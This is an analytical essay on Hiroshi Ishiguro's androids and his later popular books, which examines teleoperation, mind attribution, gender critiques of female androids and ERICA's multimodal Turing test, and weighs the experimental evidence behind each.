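# Hiroshi Ishiguro's later books on robots, androids and what a human is

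## Ishiguro's androids and his books up to 2011

Hiroshi Ishiguro, born in 1963 in Shiga Prefecture near Kyoto, is a Japanese roboticist who builds androids, robots that look like humans and usually have silicone skin. He is a professor at Osaka University and directs a laboratory named after him at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), in the Keihanna science city south of Kyoto. His best-known machine is a copy of himself. He also writes popular books in Japanese on what we can learn from androids about the people who build, operate and talk to them.

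Ishiguro wanted to be an oil painter but turned to computer vision because of mild colour-blindness, according to *Android Science*, a 2006 profile in Scientific American. He took his doctorate in engineering at Osaka in 1991. The first robots he built to interact with people were plainly machines. One looked like a dustbin with arms and another like an overgrown insect, and people could not relate to either, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *I, Geminoid*, which draws on a 2010 profile by the journalist Erico Guizzo. Roboticists at the time mostly left a robot's looks to industrial designers, but Ishiguro made them a research question.

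### From a child's copy to a featureless doll

Around 2002, Ishiguro took a cast of his four-year-old daughter and used it to build a child android, Repliee R1. A child's body has little room for actuators (the devices that move a robot's joints and skin), and the copy moved in jerks, so he switched to adults. With the Tokyo company Kokoro, he built an android copy of the newscaster Ayako Fujii, Repliee Q1expo, and showed it at the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi. It had 42 quiet, air-driven actuators in its upper body. Their compressor was the size of a refrigerator, so the android stayed seated on a stool.

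The copy of Ishiguro followed in 2006. He called it Geminoid HI-1, from the Latin *geminus*, "twin", and "Geminoid" has since meant an android that copies a particular living person. In *Representing Personal Presence with a Teleoperated Android*, Nishio, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) describe how they made it. They moulded the skin from a cast of Ishiguro, corrected the shape by hand using MRI scans and photographs, and fitted fifty air-driven actuators, thirteen of them in the face.

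HI-1 is also a teleoperated robot, meaning that a person controls its speech or movement from a distance. The operator watches the robot and its surroundings on two monitors and speaks into a microphone. An infrared system tracks the corners of the operator's mouth so that the robot's lips move with the words, and software adds the breathing and blinking. Nishio and colleagues explain that they used an operator because no autonomous robot of the time, meaning one whose program chooses its words and movements, could talk like a human being. This let the team study how people respond to an android in real conversation without waiting for better artificial intelligence.

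Ishiguro's next well-known design, the Telenoid R1, went in the opposite direction. Osaka University and ATR presented the teleoperated robot on 1 August 2010. It was about 80 centimetres long, with a bald head, a doll-like face and stubs for arms. According to *Japan's new robot brings visitors home by video-phone* (2010), its developers promised that users would feel "as if an acquaintance in the distance is next to you". In one demonstration, the robot relayed the voice and gestures of a grandchild telling a grandfather that a visit would have to wait because the private tutor had come.

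The Telenoid's blankness is deliberate. ATR describes this "minimal design", which it also used for a phone-sized android called the Elfoid, as the minimum needed for people to recognise a figure as human at a glance, with nothing to mark it as male or female, old or young. A Geminoid can represent only one person, but Ishiguro's laboratory says in Osaka University's *Telenoid* that the Telenoid's design allows it to represent anybody.

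### The constructive approach

Ishiguro and his colleagues developed all of these machines using one method, which they call the constructive approach. They study a human ability by building a machine that seems to have it and observing how people respond. Ishiguro (2014) sets out the steps in *ロボットメディアの将来* ("The future of robot media"), a column for Japanese computer scientists. Engineers can get hints from brain science and cognitive science, but not instructions for building anything. They have to turn the hints into a hypothesis about how a more humanlike system is put together, and build the system on that hypothesis. If people find the result more humanlike, brain and cognitive scientists test the hypothesis, and engineers use the findings in the next robot.

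In the slides of a 2019 lecture, *人と関わるロボットの研究開発* ("Research and development of robots that interact with people"), Ishiguro gives a reason for building robots rather than studying people directly. He says that the analytic sciences have divided human intelligence into parts such as memory, calculation and inference, and that somebody now has to find out how the parts work together. Anyone building a robot has to do this, because a robot with unconnected parts does nothing.

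In Ishiguro's work on small movements, a flaw in one android led to an experiment and then to a feature of a later android. The daughter's android had looked wrong because it moved badly. People breathe, blink and shift even when they believe they are still. The hypothesis was that these micro-movements are much of what makes a body look alive, and Repliee Q1expo had enough actuators to produce them. Ishiguro sat the android behind a curtain, told participants that their task was to name the colour of a cloth, and drew the curtain back for two seconds. When the android sat motionless, 70 per cent of participants realised that they had seen a robot, compared with only 30 per cent when it made micro-movements. The next android, Geminoid HI-1, had software that generated such movements continuously, whatever the operator was doing.

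The comparison isolates the effect of movement, because face, skin and clothes were the same in both conditions. A robot with a metal face would not have worked, since nobody would have taken it for a person however it moved. But participants saw the android for only two seconds, while looking for a cloth. Ishiguro told Scientific American that people might mistake an android for a human for two seconds or ten, but never for a whole day. The experiment also adds little to the last part of the loop, because it shows that movement matters to observers without explaining what in the observer's brain responds to it.

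With the Geminoid, Ishiguro could ask whether a copy of someone, speaking with that person's own voice, gives the sense of being with that person. Nishio and colleagues tested this with two children, whom they thought most likely to notice: Ishiguro's daughter, by then ten years old, and a researcher's four-year-old son, who did not know Ishiguro. On two days, two weeks apart, each child talked, played word games and watched videos, sometimes with Ishiguro and sometimes with the Geminoid, which he operated from elsewhere. Nobody told the children whose copy it was or who was speaking.

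Both children were frightened at first. In his first task with the Geminoid, the boy spoke only about 1 per cent as much as his partner. In the same task with the real Ishiguro, he spoke more than his partner did. Two weeks later the difference had almost gone. The daughter worked out that her father was controlling the robot from another place. She found its movements strange, said it did not look like him, and preferred the real one, partly because the robot could not play video games with her. The boy met the real Ishiguro before he had seen the Geminoid. Ishiguro was limiting his movements to match the android's so that the two could be compared. After that first session the boy insisted that the man was a robot, although he granted that he was alive and breathing.

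The team concluded that children get used to a Geminoid but that it conveys the operator's personal presence only partly. With only two children, they rightly ran no statistics. Still, the daughter's reaction counts against the hope that a good enough cast of the face will also convey the person's presence. It also suggests the question, which Ishiguro then took up in print, of which elements of a person the sense of presence depends on.

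### The books of 2009 and 2011

*ロボットとは何か* ("What is a robot?") appeared in 2009 as a shinsho, a Japanese format of short, inexpensive paperbacks for general readers. Its subtitle, *人の心を映す鏡*, "a mirror of the human mind", fairly describes Ishiguro's position in those years. A year earlier, Ishiguro (2008) had presented the same idea to engineers in drier terms in *From everyday robots to androids*, arguing that robot-builders need knowledge from cognitive science and that cognitive scientists can use the finished robots to test their hypotheses. For engineers this is a proposal about method, but it is more personal for general readers because it tests their own responses to the machine.

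The second book is *どうすれば「人」を創れるか* ("How can one make a human?", 2011), whose subtitle means "I, who became an android". In the contents list accompanying the English edition, *How Human Is Human?* (2020), its twelve chapters go from everyday robots through the Geminoid to the Telenoid and a cushion called the Hugvie. The book develops two lines of argument.

The first concerns the operator, who mostly watches monitors, presses buttons and talks while running a Geminoid. After a while, Ishiguro writes, "you start to feel like it's your own body", and the people talking to the robot start to treat it as you. Operators report feeling a touch when somebody touches the android. Ishiguro draws a broad conclusion from this about the self, which he calls "a fragile array of sensations", and he applies it to his own life. Because his android did not age, he lost weight and had cosmetic surgery until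 he looked like it again. He wrote that he had recovered the identity it had taken from him.

The inventor's anecdotes are weak evidence, but better evidence exists. In lecture slides titled *ロボットと未来社会* ("Robots and the society of the future"), Ishiguro explains the illusion with a standard model of how the brain recognises its own body. When the brain sends an order to move an arm, it also predicts what the movement will look like. If it then sees an arm move as predicted, it takes that arm as its own. On this account, sensation from the muscles is not strictly necessary, and a match between intention and sight might be enough.

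His group tested this in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2013. Participants kept still and moved an android's hands through a brain-machine interface, a system that reads commands from brain activity. Without warning, the experimenters then gave the android an injection in the hand. Participants reported a stronger sense that the hand was theirs when it had moved as they intended than when it had not moved, and their palms sweated more. Sweating is hard to fake, so this supports the participants' reports. But the evidence is for an illusion about a hand during a short session, which is much less than the book's suggestion that a person can come to live in a second body.

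The other argument starts from the listener and is about how little of a human form is enough to make somebody seem present. The Telenoid has no distinct age, sex or individual features. The Hugvie is simpler still, a cushion in roughly human shape with a pocket in the head for a mobile phone, so that the user hugs it while a voice speaks close to the ear. Ishiguro's team developed it in a project that ran from 2010 to 2015. The project's final report, *人の存在を伝達する携帯型遠隔操作アンドロイドの研究開発* ("Research and development of portable teleoperated androids that convey human presence"), gives the team's working hypothesis that people feel somebody is really there when they get humanlike cues through at least two senses, such as voice and touch or appearance and touch, and that their imagination fills in the rest.

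Ishiguro cites as evidence a study in which participants talked with a stranger of the opposite sex for fifteen minutes, either by phone alone or while hugging a Hugvie. The researchers took blood and saliva samples before and after the conversation. Cortisol, a stress hormone, fell in those who had held the cushion, and the difference from the phone group was statistically significant. The study does not settle the hypothesis about two senses, because hugging any soft object might lower cortisol and the study compared the Hugvie only with a phone.

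### The English translation and its foreign readers

*How Human Is Human?* is Tony Gonzalez's English translation of the 2011 book. Its publisher dates the Japanese original to 28 October 2014, which is most likely the date of a later paperback. The chapter on the Hugvie cushion may come from that edition, since the project behind the cushion began only in October 2010. The magazine Nautilus, which interviewed Ishiguro in March 2026, called it his "2020 book". The foreign reviews therefore assess ideas that were about ten years old, not his current thinking.

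The sharpest criticism came from Asian Review of Books' *How Human Is Human?*, which objected that Ishiguro's androids talk, lecture and act in plays "only because there is a human somewhere at the controls". English-language debate about humans and machines is about autonomy, learning and speech recognition, which the book barely covers. The reviewer saw no need to send an android abroad to give a lecture, and said people working from home could just use Zoom. Poulton's *Review—How Human is Human?* (2021) was friendlier but agreed that the robots depend on human control, calling them "essentially puppets". Poulton is a scholar of Japanese theatre who knows Ishiguro through the playwright Oriza Hirata, Ishiguro's partner in android theatre. He also found the book out of date, disliked its English title, and observed that nobody outside Ishiguro's circle carries an Elfoid instead of a phone.

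This is a correct description of the Geminoid and the Telenoid, and Ishiguro had never hidden that people control them remotely. How much this damages the book depends on the claim. The feeling that the robot's hand is one's own requires an operator, and the Telenoid is meant to convey one person's presence to another. In these cases the operator is part of what Ishiguro is studying. McCarty (2021), in *contributions from robotics & from alerts to neuroculturalism*, a note to fellow scholars in the digital humanities, was surprised to find that the remote control was what made the experiments brilliant.

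The objection weakens the book's bolder remarks. Ishiguro writes that Geminoids sometimes seem to him "more human than we are", but the person at the console supplied any wit or warmth people found in a Geminoid's conversation, so the remark can be true at most of its face and bearing. A teleoperated android also cannot answer the question in the Japanese title, because a living human supplies the part that is hardest to make. Ishiguro's later work on autonomous robots addresses that part, and in 2026 he told Nautilus that his own Geminoid now speaks through a language model.

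His later books on the subject, two of them again shinsho, are these:

- **2015:** *アンドロイドは人間になれるか* ("Can androids become human?"), a shinsho on androids in public and why people see a mind in them.
- **2018:** *僕がロボットをつくる理由*, or *Why I Create Robots*, on food, clothing, housing, love and work in a life with robots.
- **2021:** *ロボットと人間 人とは何か* ("Robots and humans: what is a person?"), a shinsho on what a robot needs in order to deal with people as a person does.
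- **2025:** *いのちの未来* ("The future of life"), on where human beings may go as they merge with their technology.

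## Why people see a mind in an android: the 2015 book

Bungeishunju published *アンドロイドは人間になれるか* ("Can androids become human?") as a shinsho in 2015. The 2011 book was mainly about an android's operator and the person listening to it. By 2015 Ishiguro's androids had acted in plays, sat in a shop window, sold clothes and hosted a television programme, so his evidence now came from audiences, customers and viewers.

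Ishiguro argues that people respond to an android much as they respond to a person, even though a program or a human operator supplies everything it says. The mind they perceive may therefore lie in the observer and not in the machine. The general term for taking a thing to have thoughts, feelings or intentions is mind attribution. Ishiguro made the argument again in a 2016 lecture printed in a Fujitsu magazine. His examples included the theatre, the shop window and the sales trial.

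### On stage and in the department store

When Ishiguro put an android on stage, almost everyone in the audience said afterwards that they had felt a humanlike mind in it. But Ishiguro told his listeners that the robot was only replaying simple movements and lines from a program. He did not say how many people watched or what they were asked.

The wording matters because people at a play have already agreed to treat the figures on stage as having minds. An actress playing a widow need not be grieving, and someone else wrote her lines, just as someone wrote the android's. Spectators who felt a mind in the android may have felt the mind of the character, which the playwright wrote and they imagined. To find out what the android added, Ishiguro would have to compare it with a human actor or a plain puppet in the same part.

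Ishiguro also seated a female android in a department store window, with software that recognised faces and a simple model of emotion that made it smile. This is a cleaner case because the people who saw it had not bought tickets. Many passers-by smiled back when the android caught their eye. The historian Odori (2022), in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, religion and gender"), describes what is probably the same display, a 2012 Valentine's event called "Do androids fall in love too?". The android held chocolates and turned its head while shoppers called out to it. Odori names it as ERICA, but Ishiguro unveiled ERICA only in 2015, so it was more likely Geminoid F, his female android of 2010. The smiles are good evidence that a moving face draws a social response, but weaker evidence that people saw a mind in the android, since they can return a smile before forming any view of who or what is smiling.

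In another trial, an android called Minami worked as a sales assistant alongside human staff, and its sales were among the highest. In autumn 2015 Ishiguro described Minami to the magazine *くらし塾 きんゆう塾* as a familiar figure at a department store in Osaka. He explains its success by saying that customers can relax with a robot because they need not worry about its feelings, and that they end up buying when it compliments them. He compares it to a vending machine. People know that a shop assistant may give the wrong change, but many trust the machine to get it right.

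This explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument. If Ishiguro is right, customers trusted Minami because they took it for a machine that earned no commission and had no reason to lie. But its compliments also worked, even though praise from something with no opinions should be worth nothing. Customers seem to have treated the android as a person when it praised them, but as a machine when they wondered whether it was after their money. People may attribute to an android only the parts of a mind that are pleasant or useful.

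### The storyteller and the television host

Ishiguro built an android copy of Katsura Beicho, a master of rakugo whom the Japanese government had named a Living National Treasure. In rakugo, one seated performer tells a comic story and plays all the characters. Ishiguro said in the 2016 lecture that everybody notices at first that the android is a robot, but they stop caring once the story draws them in. Rakugo suits an android unusually well because the performer stays on a cushion, the stories are largely traditional, and the audience doesn't expect an answer.

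In a conversation with a producer at the advertising agency Dentsu in *Matsukoroid* (Ishiguro and Kishi, 2015), Ishiguro also called androids of performers a medium for recording a person's existence, since they do not age and have no limit on their time. Poulton, reviewing the 2011 book in translation, remarked that androids make us think of our own mortality. Beicho's android is the plainest example, because the storyteller had died by the time of the Dentsu conversation and the android remained.

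The largest of these public trials began with a talk at Dentsu in July 2013, where Ishiguro asked the staff to think about how androids could become mainstream. They proposed a copy of Matsuko Deluxe, a cross-dressing television personality whom nearly everyone in Japan would recognise. The android, Matsukoroid, hosted a one-off programme in December 2014 and then a series, *マツコとマツコ* ("Matsuko and Matsuko"), which ran for 26 episodes from April to September 2015. Ishiguro supervised the series, and each episode included one or two experiments.

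Ishiguro, Kishi and Yoshimuta (2017), in *アンドロイドメディアの可能性とマツコロイド* ("The potential of android media and Matsukoroid"), report on these trials. The android could move its head, eyes, mouth and eyebrows and lift its right hand. Sometimes Matsuko spoke through it remotely, wearing a headset that sent head movements to the android, and sometimes an impressionist called Hori spoke through it. In other trials a synthetic voice read out text. In the babysitting trial, staff either wrote this text beforehand or typed it on the spot.

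The team sat the android at a rural bus stop, with Matsuko operating it. People took it for the real Matsuko until they came close, within four or five metres by one local's estimate. The team suspected that an elderly person who chatted with it for several minutes at close range never realised it was an android. Groups of schoolgirls brought it their problems and went away satisfied. One of them said she might not have talked so much to the real Matsuko. Matsuko also found the conversations easier, with no need to put up a front.

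Hori took over for a trial in the home of Motoko Obayashi, a former volleyball player who lived alone. On the first day she sat at the far end of the sofa from Matsukoroid and slept with her back to it. From the second day she sat closer, told it about personal matters, and fell asleep facing it in under ten minutes. She knew throughout that Hori was doing the talking. Small children were frightened at first but soon played and ate with the android. They also ate their broccoli when it told them to, which their mothers usually struggled to get them to do.

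Matsukoroid did less well as a television salesman. It sold diamond necklaces about as well as a human presenter or slightly better, but a human was also on screen reacting to its pitch. The team then had androids sell king crab on their own, with a reasoned account of its contents and flavour. Sales fell far short of what human presenters achieve, although the shopping programme drew its largest audience yet. Ishiguro and his co-authors suggest that food may need a seller who can share the pleasure of eating it, and also that viewers who found only androids selling crab at five in the morning may have doubted the offer was real. If the first explanation is right, viewers were happy to listen to Matsukoroid but did not believe it knew what crab tastes like.

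Ishiguro was most interested in how Matsuko changed. At their first meeting, Matsuko called the android creepy. In the early episodes, people kept arguing about whether it was a good likeness, but later they treated it as a separate personality. By the end, Matsuko was carefully drying the android's wet hands after a game of scooping goldfish, and said it could stay on after Matsuko's death. Just before the crew switched the android off in the last episode, it asked what Matsuko thought of it, and Matsuko answered, "I like you."

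This is a charming record but a poor experiment, as Ishiguro and his two co-authors more or less admit. They say they had too few participants, ran no statistical tests, and probably judged the results with some bias. They take Matsuko's last answer as sincere because Matsuko hates lying even on television, but Matsuko is a professional entertainer who was closing a series on camera. Ishiguro also wanted the programme to win the public over to androids, and his co-authors worked for the advertising agency and the broadcaster that made it. The small details of behaviour, such as where Obayashi sat and how she slept, are better evidence than anything people said about their feelings.

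### Does the mind lie in the observer?

These cases support the claim that people attribute a mind, or parts of one, to androids. They give much weaker support to the claim that a mind is nothing more than what observers attribute.

One difficulty is again that the android had a human operator. The schoolgirls who confided in Matsukoroid felt understood because Matsuko was listening and did understand them. Such a case cannot show that people see minds where there are none.

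Obayashi's three days are more revealing. She knew about Hori, yet she seems to have treated Matsukoroid as a third person, separate from both Hori and Matsuko, and the programme's staff came to do the same. No such person existed, so the observers did supply something themselves. But it resembles what people supply when they talk to a ventriloquist's dummy and follow a character performed by a human being.

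The androids that ran on programs avoid this problem but raise another. Ishiguro describes the android on stage as merely replaying its program. That description only makes sense if the audience was wrong to see a mind in it, and they could be wrong only if there is some fact about whether it had a mind apart from their impression. If a mind were nothing but attribution, the robot would have had one for as long as the spectators felt that it did. Attribution also requires a mind, so an account that explains every mind by an observer's attribution still has to explain the observer's mind.

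Still, nobody has direct access to another person's mind. We judge one another by faces, voices and timing, the same cues that an android gives. If those cues mislead us about a robot, they are weaker evidence of minds in people than we thought. This is a real worry about how we know that others have minds, but it does not show what a mind is.

Ishiguro makes only the more modest claim in these places. In the 2016 lecture he asks whether the mind is something objective or merely our imagination, but does not answer. In the paper on Matsukoroid, he and his co-authors say that further research must explain why so many people accepted the android as an independent personality. The AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara went further in a 2017 book. As Odori summarises it, Matsubara holds that whether an AI has a mind depends on how people perceive it, and that if it is more convenient and comfortable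 to suppose that it has one, then it does.

### Which humans count as fully human

Ishiguro asks in the title whether androids can become human, and he also asks which humans count as fully human. Any requirements that exclude androids, such as a body of flesh or the ability to move and talk unaided, risk excluding some people too. In the 2016 lecture he says that flesh no longer defines a human being. In the autumn 2015 interview he mentions experiments in which people who could not move their bodies, for instance because of spinal injuries, controlled an android with their brain waves and had the satisfaction of feeling that they themselves were moving.

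This works as an argument against defining humanity by an intact body, since nobody thinks that a person with a spinal injury is less human. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that minds lie in the observer. A patient who can neither move nor speak gives visitors very few cues, while Matsukoroid, the television android, gave them plenty. If observers' responses settled who has a mind, Matsukoroid would have a stronger claim to one than the patient. To explain why that result is wrong, Ishiguro has to accept that the patient has a mind whether or not anyone in the room can detect it.

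### The female androids

Observers also attribute a sex to an android, and this has drawn the most pointed Japanese criticism. Odori notes that companies and engineers in Japan use female androids as receptionists, visitor guides, announcers, models and idols. None plays a company president, a university president or a supreme court judge. Odori concludes that male planners, engineers and clients have copied the average working woman's position into their machines, and recommends that society not actively use beautiful female androids that reinforce old forms of discrimination.

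Many of Odori's examples come from other makers, but some are Ishiguro's, including his shop-window android and ERICA. ERICA copies no living person. Its designers used computer graphics to combine the features of beautiful faces into a "perfect" one, and Ishiguro said he wanted to test how readily people would accept an android whose looks and voice were wholly synthetic. In 2017, according to TJF's *What Is It to Be Human?*, he launched a project to train an "androidol", an android idol that would learn by talking with its fans. The androids he discussed with Kishi as lasting records of individual talent, by contrast, were those of Beicho, Leonardo da Vinci and Matsuko. This difference generally supports Odori's argument, although Ishiguro's early copy of the newscaster Ayako Fujii is an exception.

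The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues more generally that roboticists build conventional ideas of sex and gender into robots' bodies and then present them as natural, according to Borthwick's (2020) review of her 2017 book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. She borrows the term "cultural genitals" for the outward signs from which people infer a sex. Borthwick finds this the most provocative part of the book but complains that Robertson relies heavily on media texts, includes only two sustained passages of fieldwork, and treats robots as if their makers' society determined everything about them.

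Robertson's idea fits Ishiguro's own account of attribution closely. If people complete an android from a few cues, a young woman's face is one of those cues, and they will fill in the rest with what they already expect of young women. Some experimental evidence suggests that robots can also strengthen such expectations. Kureha (2023), in *構築的技術哲学としてのクリティカル・ロボティクス* ("Critical robotics as a constructive philosophy of technology"), describes a study in which Song-Nichols and Young showed videos of robots to children aged six to eight. Gender stereotyping increased among children who watched a robot in a stereotyped role, such as a female secretary, and decreased among those who watched one in a counter-stereotyped role, such as a female construction worker. Because the study used videos and not androids, it supports the worry about Minami or ERICA only indirectly. Kureha, a philosopher, had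 funding from a research programme that Ishiguro led.

Ishiguro's research purpose is a partial defence, and Odori exempts androids that cognitive neuroscience and psychology need. The Telenoid, which has no visible sex, also shows that he does not always give his robots a pretty face. Ishiguro and Kishi discuss how ERICA's program gave it two desires, to rest and to be praised, so that it would say it did not want to work. It was therefore not simply obliging, but a beautiful young woman who is lazy and likes compliments is a stereotype too. Odori's exemption only partly covers the department store trials, because Ishiguro was running experiments while the shop was selling clothes.

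## What a humanlike robot must be able to do: the 2021 book

In the 2015 book Ishiguro mainly asked what people see in an android. In *ロボットと人間 人とは何か* ("Robots and humans: what is a person?"), which Iwanami Shoten published in November 2021, he turns to what the machine needs. This is the most systematic of his later books. According to the contents list in the National Diet Library's catalogue, the prologue covers the pandemic and the uses of teleoperated robots. The first chapter, "The essence of human beings, learned from robot research", goes from the Geminoid and the constructive approach to six human functions: intelligence, embodiment, the integration of several senses, intention and desire, consciousness, and social relations. The chapter ends with a roadmap for robot development and a test of how humanlike a robot is. The second chapter is about conversational robots and the society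 they would live in.

The contents list only names the six functions, but Ishiguro had discussed the same six in his 2019 lecture on robots that interact with people. He distinguished them from basic functions such as manipulators, sensors and speech recognition. His roadmap for 2017 to 2027 listed the science alongside jobs for robots, including receptionist, shop assistant, language teacher, consultant and companion. The reports on his research projects show how far his group had got.

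### ERICA and the six functions

The group tried out most of these functions on ERICA (ERATO Intelligent Conversational Android), the android with the computer-composed face. ERATO, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), funded the work from 2014 to March 2021. Ishiguro and his colleagues presented ERICA in August 2015 as a platform for research on autonomous conversation. Osaka University, Kyoto University and ATR each had one. It could not walk. It mostly held three kinds of conversation: listening to somebody talk, giving a practice job interview, and getting to know a stranger. *Human-Like Embodied AI Interviewer* (2024) describes its later use interviewing people at an international conference.

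In the slides of an earlier lecture, Ishiguro described two ways to give a robot intelligence. Engineers could collect huge numbers of exchanges on every topic, as chatbot makers did, or they could write a story in advance, which allowed more complex conversation on a few topics. His group also worked with the telecoms company NTT on debate, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme of argument. In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry must be a British subject. The evidence is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born there are British subjects.

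The group found clever ways for robots to hold a conversation with hardly any intelligence. Two small tabletop robots called CommU could keep a conversation going without recognising anything the person said. One robot asked the other a question, then asked the person the same question, or it commented on the other's answer and invited the person to agree. Customers talking to the sales android in the department store chose what to say from a touch panel. Ishiguro used these cases to ask whether people really understand each other in ordinary conversation. The question is fair but belongs with the 2015 book's argument, because it suggests that a robot can seem to follow a conversation with almost nothing inside.

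Embodiment is about what a body adds. ERICA's software generated head, waist and face movements from the sound of the android's voice. A child android called ibuki moved on off-centre wheels that imitated the bounce of walking, so that people could take it along with them. *ERICA* (2021) compared the android with Nora, an on-screen character, as company for people in Covid quarantine, who spoke to ERICA by video call. They rated ERICA as significantly more empathetic and attentive. Some said its gestures reflected their emotions, although the gestures were unrelated to what they felt. Only 52.6 per cent preferred ERICA overall, mainly because it was slow to answer. Since everyone saw ERICA on a screen, the study is better evidence about the effect of a humanlike face and gestures than about the effect of a body in the room.

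The next function, which Ishiguro calls multimodal integration, combines what a robot hears and sees and coordinates its voice, gaze and gestures. ERICA used microphone arrays and depth cameras to find people, read their faces and recognise their speech. Other programs judged when a speaker had finished and when to nod. In a 2019 lecture, *総合的チューリング・テスト* ("The Total Turing Test"), the Dutch philosopher Jos de Mul recalled seeing this go wrong when he visited the laboratory in 2016. The other visitors spoke Japanese, but a researcher was explaining the demonstration to him in English. ERICA turned towards the two of them several times and could not reply. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes ERICA sitting with two people at once, listening to each for about a minute and then summarising the discussion.

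Ishiguro's argument depends mostly on intention and desire. In a report in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, he starts with how disappointing smart speakers are. He argues that language is ambiguous, and that people cope by working out what the other person wants. A machine that uses language has to do the same, and because it also talks, people need to work out what it wants. Ishiguro made much the same case in June 2021, a few months before the book came out. In the 2019 lecture he went further, saying that we can use language because both sides have intentions and desires, and that for a machine, becoming autonomous means having them.

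Ishiguro's last step, that the robot needs desires of its own, does not follow. He shows that a conversational robot must infer people's desires, and that people will find the robot easier to understand if its behaviour has a recognisable purpose. But a satellite navigation system is easy to understand because the driver knows what it is for, and nobody has to suppose that it wants to reach the destination.

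ERICA's model of desire had three levels, in which desires produced intentions, and intentions produced speech and movement. When ERICA met a stranger, its personal desires, such as its tastes, competed with its desire to build a relationship. The program tracked how much ERICA "liked" the person and how much each had disclosed, then chose a topic, had ERICA say more or less about itself, or kept it quiet. Ishiguro expected this competition to make the android's behaviour look human.

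In their final report on the project, *ERATO 石黒共生ヒューマンロボットインタラクションプロジェクト 事後評価（最終評価）報告書*, JST's evaluators praised the attempt because earlier conversational robots had largely lacked anything like it. But they pointed out that researchers had written the demonstration scenarios by hand, and asked how ERICA's desires should change when the situation did. They also noted that models of belief, desire and intention were an old idea, and that the project's contribution was to combine the parts in a working robot. The constructive approach is meant to produce such a robot, but ERICA's desires were still ones its designers had picked for a first meeting.

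Ishiguro had much less to show on consciousness. One diagram in his lecture separates two kinds of processing: one uses short-term memory and does not distinguish the robot from others, while the other uses long-term memory and does make that distinction. Another slide shows a system named ISHIKI, the Japanese word for consciousness. JST's evaluators list results on conversation and movement but none on consciousness.

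*A Study on Self-awareness of Humanoids and Homo Sapiens* (2023), by the philosopher Kaori Ishida, does not discuss Ishiguro, but it contains a good objection to building consciousness this way. Ishida observes that even single-celled organisms use receptors on their surface to tell themselves from others. This ability is necessary for self-awareness but not sufficient. A robot that locates and repairs damage to its own body may have the ability without being self-aware. Ishida also argues that humanoids cannot be self-aware and that people read feelings into them. This is harder to accept, because Ishida allows that an AI might acquire self-awareness from the large body of human writing, and that we could hardly tell the content of that self-awareness from our own.

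The sixth function, social relations, means behaving differently with different people. Ishiguro's ATR laboratory said that people fail to keep up long relationships with robots because robots lack this function. Its researchers have since given ERICA and other robots ways to show anger and dissatisfaction, and tested the effect of showing them when a robot tries to persuade someone. ERICA also learned to laugh along with people. According to another report in KAKEN, one model detects whether the other person has laughed, a second determines whether ERICA should join in, and a third selects a hearty or polite laugh. The predictions were not always accurate, because people differ over when to laugh.

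### The multimodal Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. De Mul explains that Turing wanted to avoid the question of whether machines can think, because philosophers did not agree on what "thinking" means. A computer customarily passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges for five minutes.

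Ishiguro's test, which he first called the Total Turing Test, compares an autonomous robot with one that a person speaks and acts through. It was meant to measure how human the autonomous robot seemed in everything it did, using psychological tests and brain measurements. Trials of a week or more would show whether people accepted the robot as a member of society. Kawahara, who led the project's speech group at Kyoto, named the test as the project's ultimate goal in *アンドロイドERICAによる人間レベルの音声対話* ("Human-level spoken dialogue with the android ERICA").

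De Mul took the test to mean that somebody in the same room must believe ERICA was human, and he doubted this was close to happening. He said that in Ishiguro's experiments 20 per cent of participants had recognised a robot within a second, and he guessed the rest would need about four seconds more. The team later renamed it the "multimodal Turing test" and excluded appearance, counting only speech, facial expression, movement and the like, and JST's evaluators approved. The change makes sense, because if two bodies are similar, any difference must come from what controls them, but it also removes the condition de Mul thought ERICA would fail.

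The best result came from the listening conversations. Many older people talked both to an autonomous ERICA and to one with a hidden operator. According to Ishiguro's final report, they rated the two about equally for ease of talking and for the impression that ERICA was listening, but their ratings for "understanding" and "empathy" differed significantly. ERICA also spent more than a year talking to visitors in ATR's lobby, and some of them thought a person was operating it. Even so, Ishiguro wrote that full-scale work on the test was still to come.

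Seeming to listen is the easy part of conversation for a machine. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes a similar program, with an on-screen character, that relies on murmurs of agreement, short comments such as "Ah that's great!" and repeating what the user has said. The user does most of the talking. ERICA did well where a few cues are enough and badly where people wanted to feel understood. JST's evaluators were also judging conversations of about five minutes, far less than a week. A robot that passed would only have matched a person operating ERICA, with its limited face and body, which is easier than matching a person face to face.

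Asking people for their impressions has a further problem, since the quarantine study found that they could read empathy into unrelated gestures. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024), a later paper, instead compares how people speak to ERICA when it is autonomous and when an operator controls it. This is useful because people may talk differently to a machine without saying so on a questionnaire.

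In March 2026 Ishiguro sounded like an opponent of such tests. "We do not have a definition of a human," he told Nautilus. "Therefore, the Turing test is meaningless." He also complained that Turing's version uses only text, which makes it easy to cheat. That complaint is consistent with the 2021 book. His argument about the missing definition is weaker, because Turing's method compares a machine with a person so that nobody has to define thinking first. Ishiguro's own test also needs people for comparison but no definition of them.

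The two positions are consistent if Ishiguro means that passing a test would not make a robot human. The multimodal test would then be a way to find out what a robot still lacks, as it was with understanding and empathy. But passing it had been his project's final goal, so by 2026 he had at least changed the emphasis. He told Nautilus that his approach is to see whether people can feel a humanlike presence, which is close to his position in 2015. The 2021 book lists what a robot needs inside, but the main evidence that ERICA had any of it was still what other people felt.

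### Operators in the pandemic

The teleoperated robot is the standard of comparison in the test, but the prologue also presents it as useful in its own right. The prologue has headings on the problems of remote meeting systems, what people might expect of teleoperated robots, and how these differ from autonomous ones. A reviewer in Asian Review of Books had thought Zoom would do instead of Ishiguro's travelling androids. In 2020 his laboratory argued that, with face-to-face meetings restricted, its work on gesture could help a robot convey the operator's intentions and attitude.

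The laboratory also pointed out that autonomous robots, too, can talk to people without infecting them. Teleoperated robots were more urgent because their human operators could already deal with an unexpected question or an upset customer, while ERICA could manage only a few minutes on a set task. JST had funded Ishiguro's work on teleoperated robots before the pandemic, as a way for older people to go on working while Japan's labour force shrinks.

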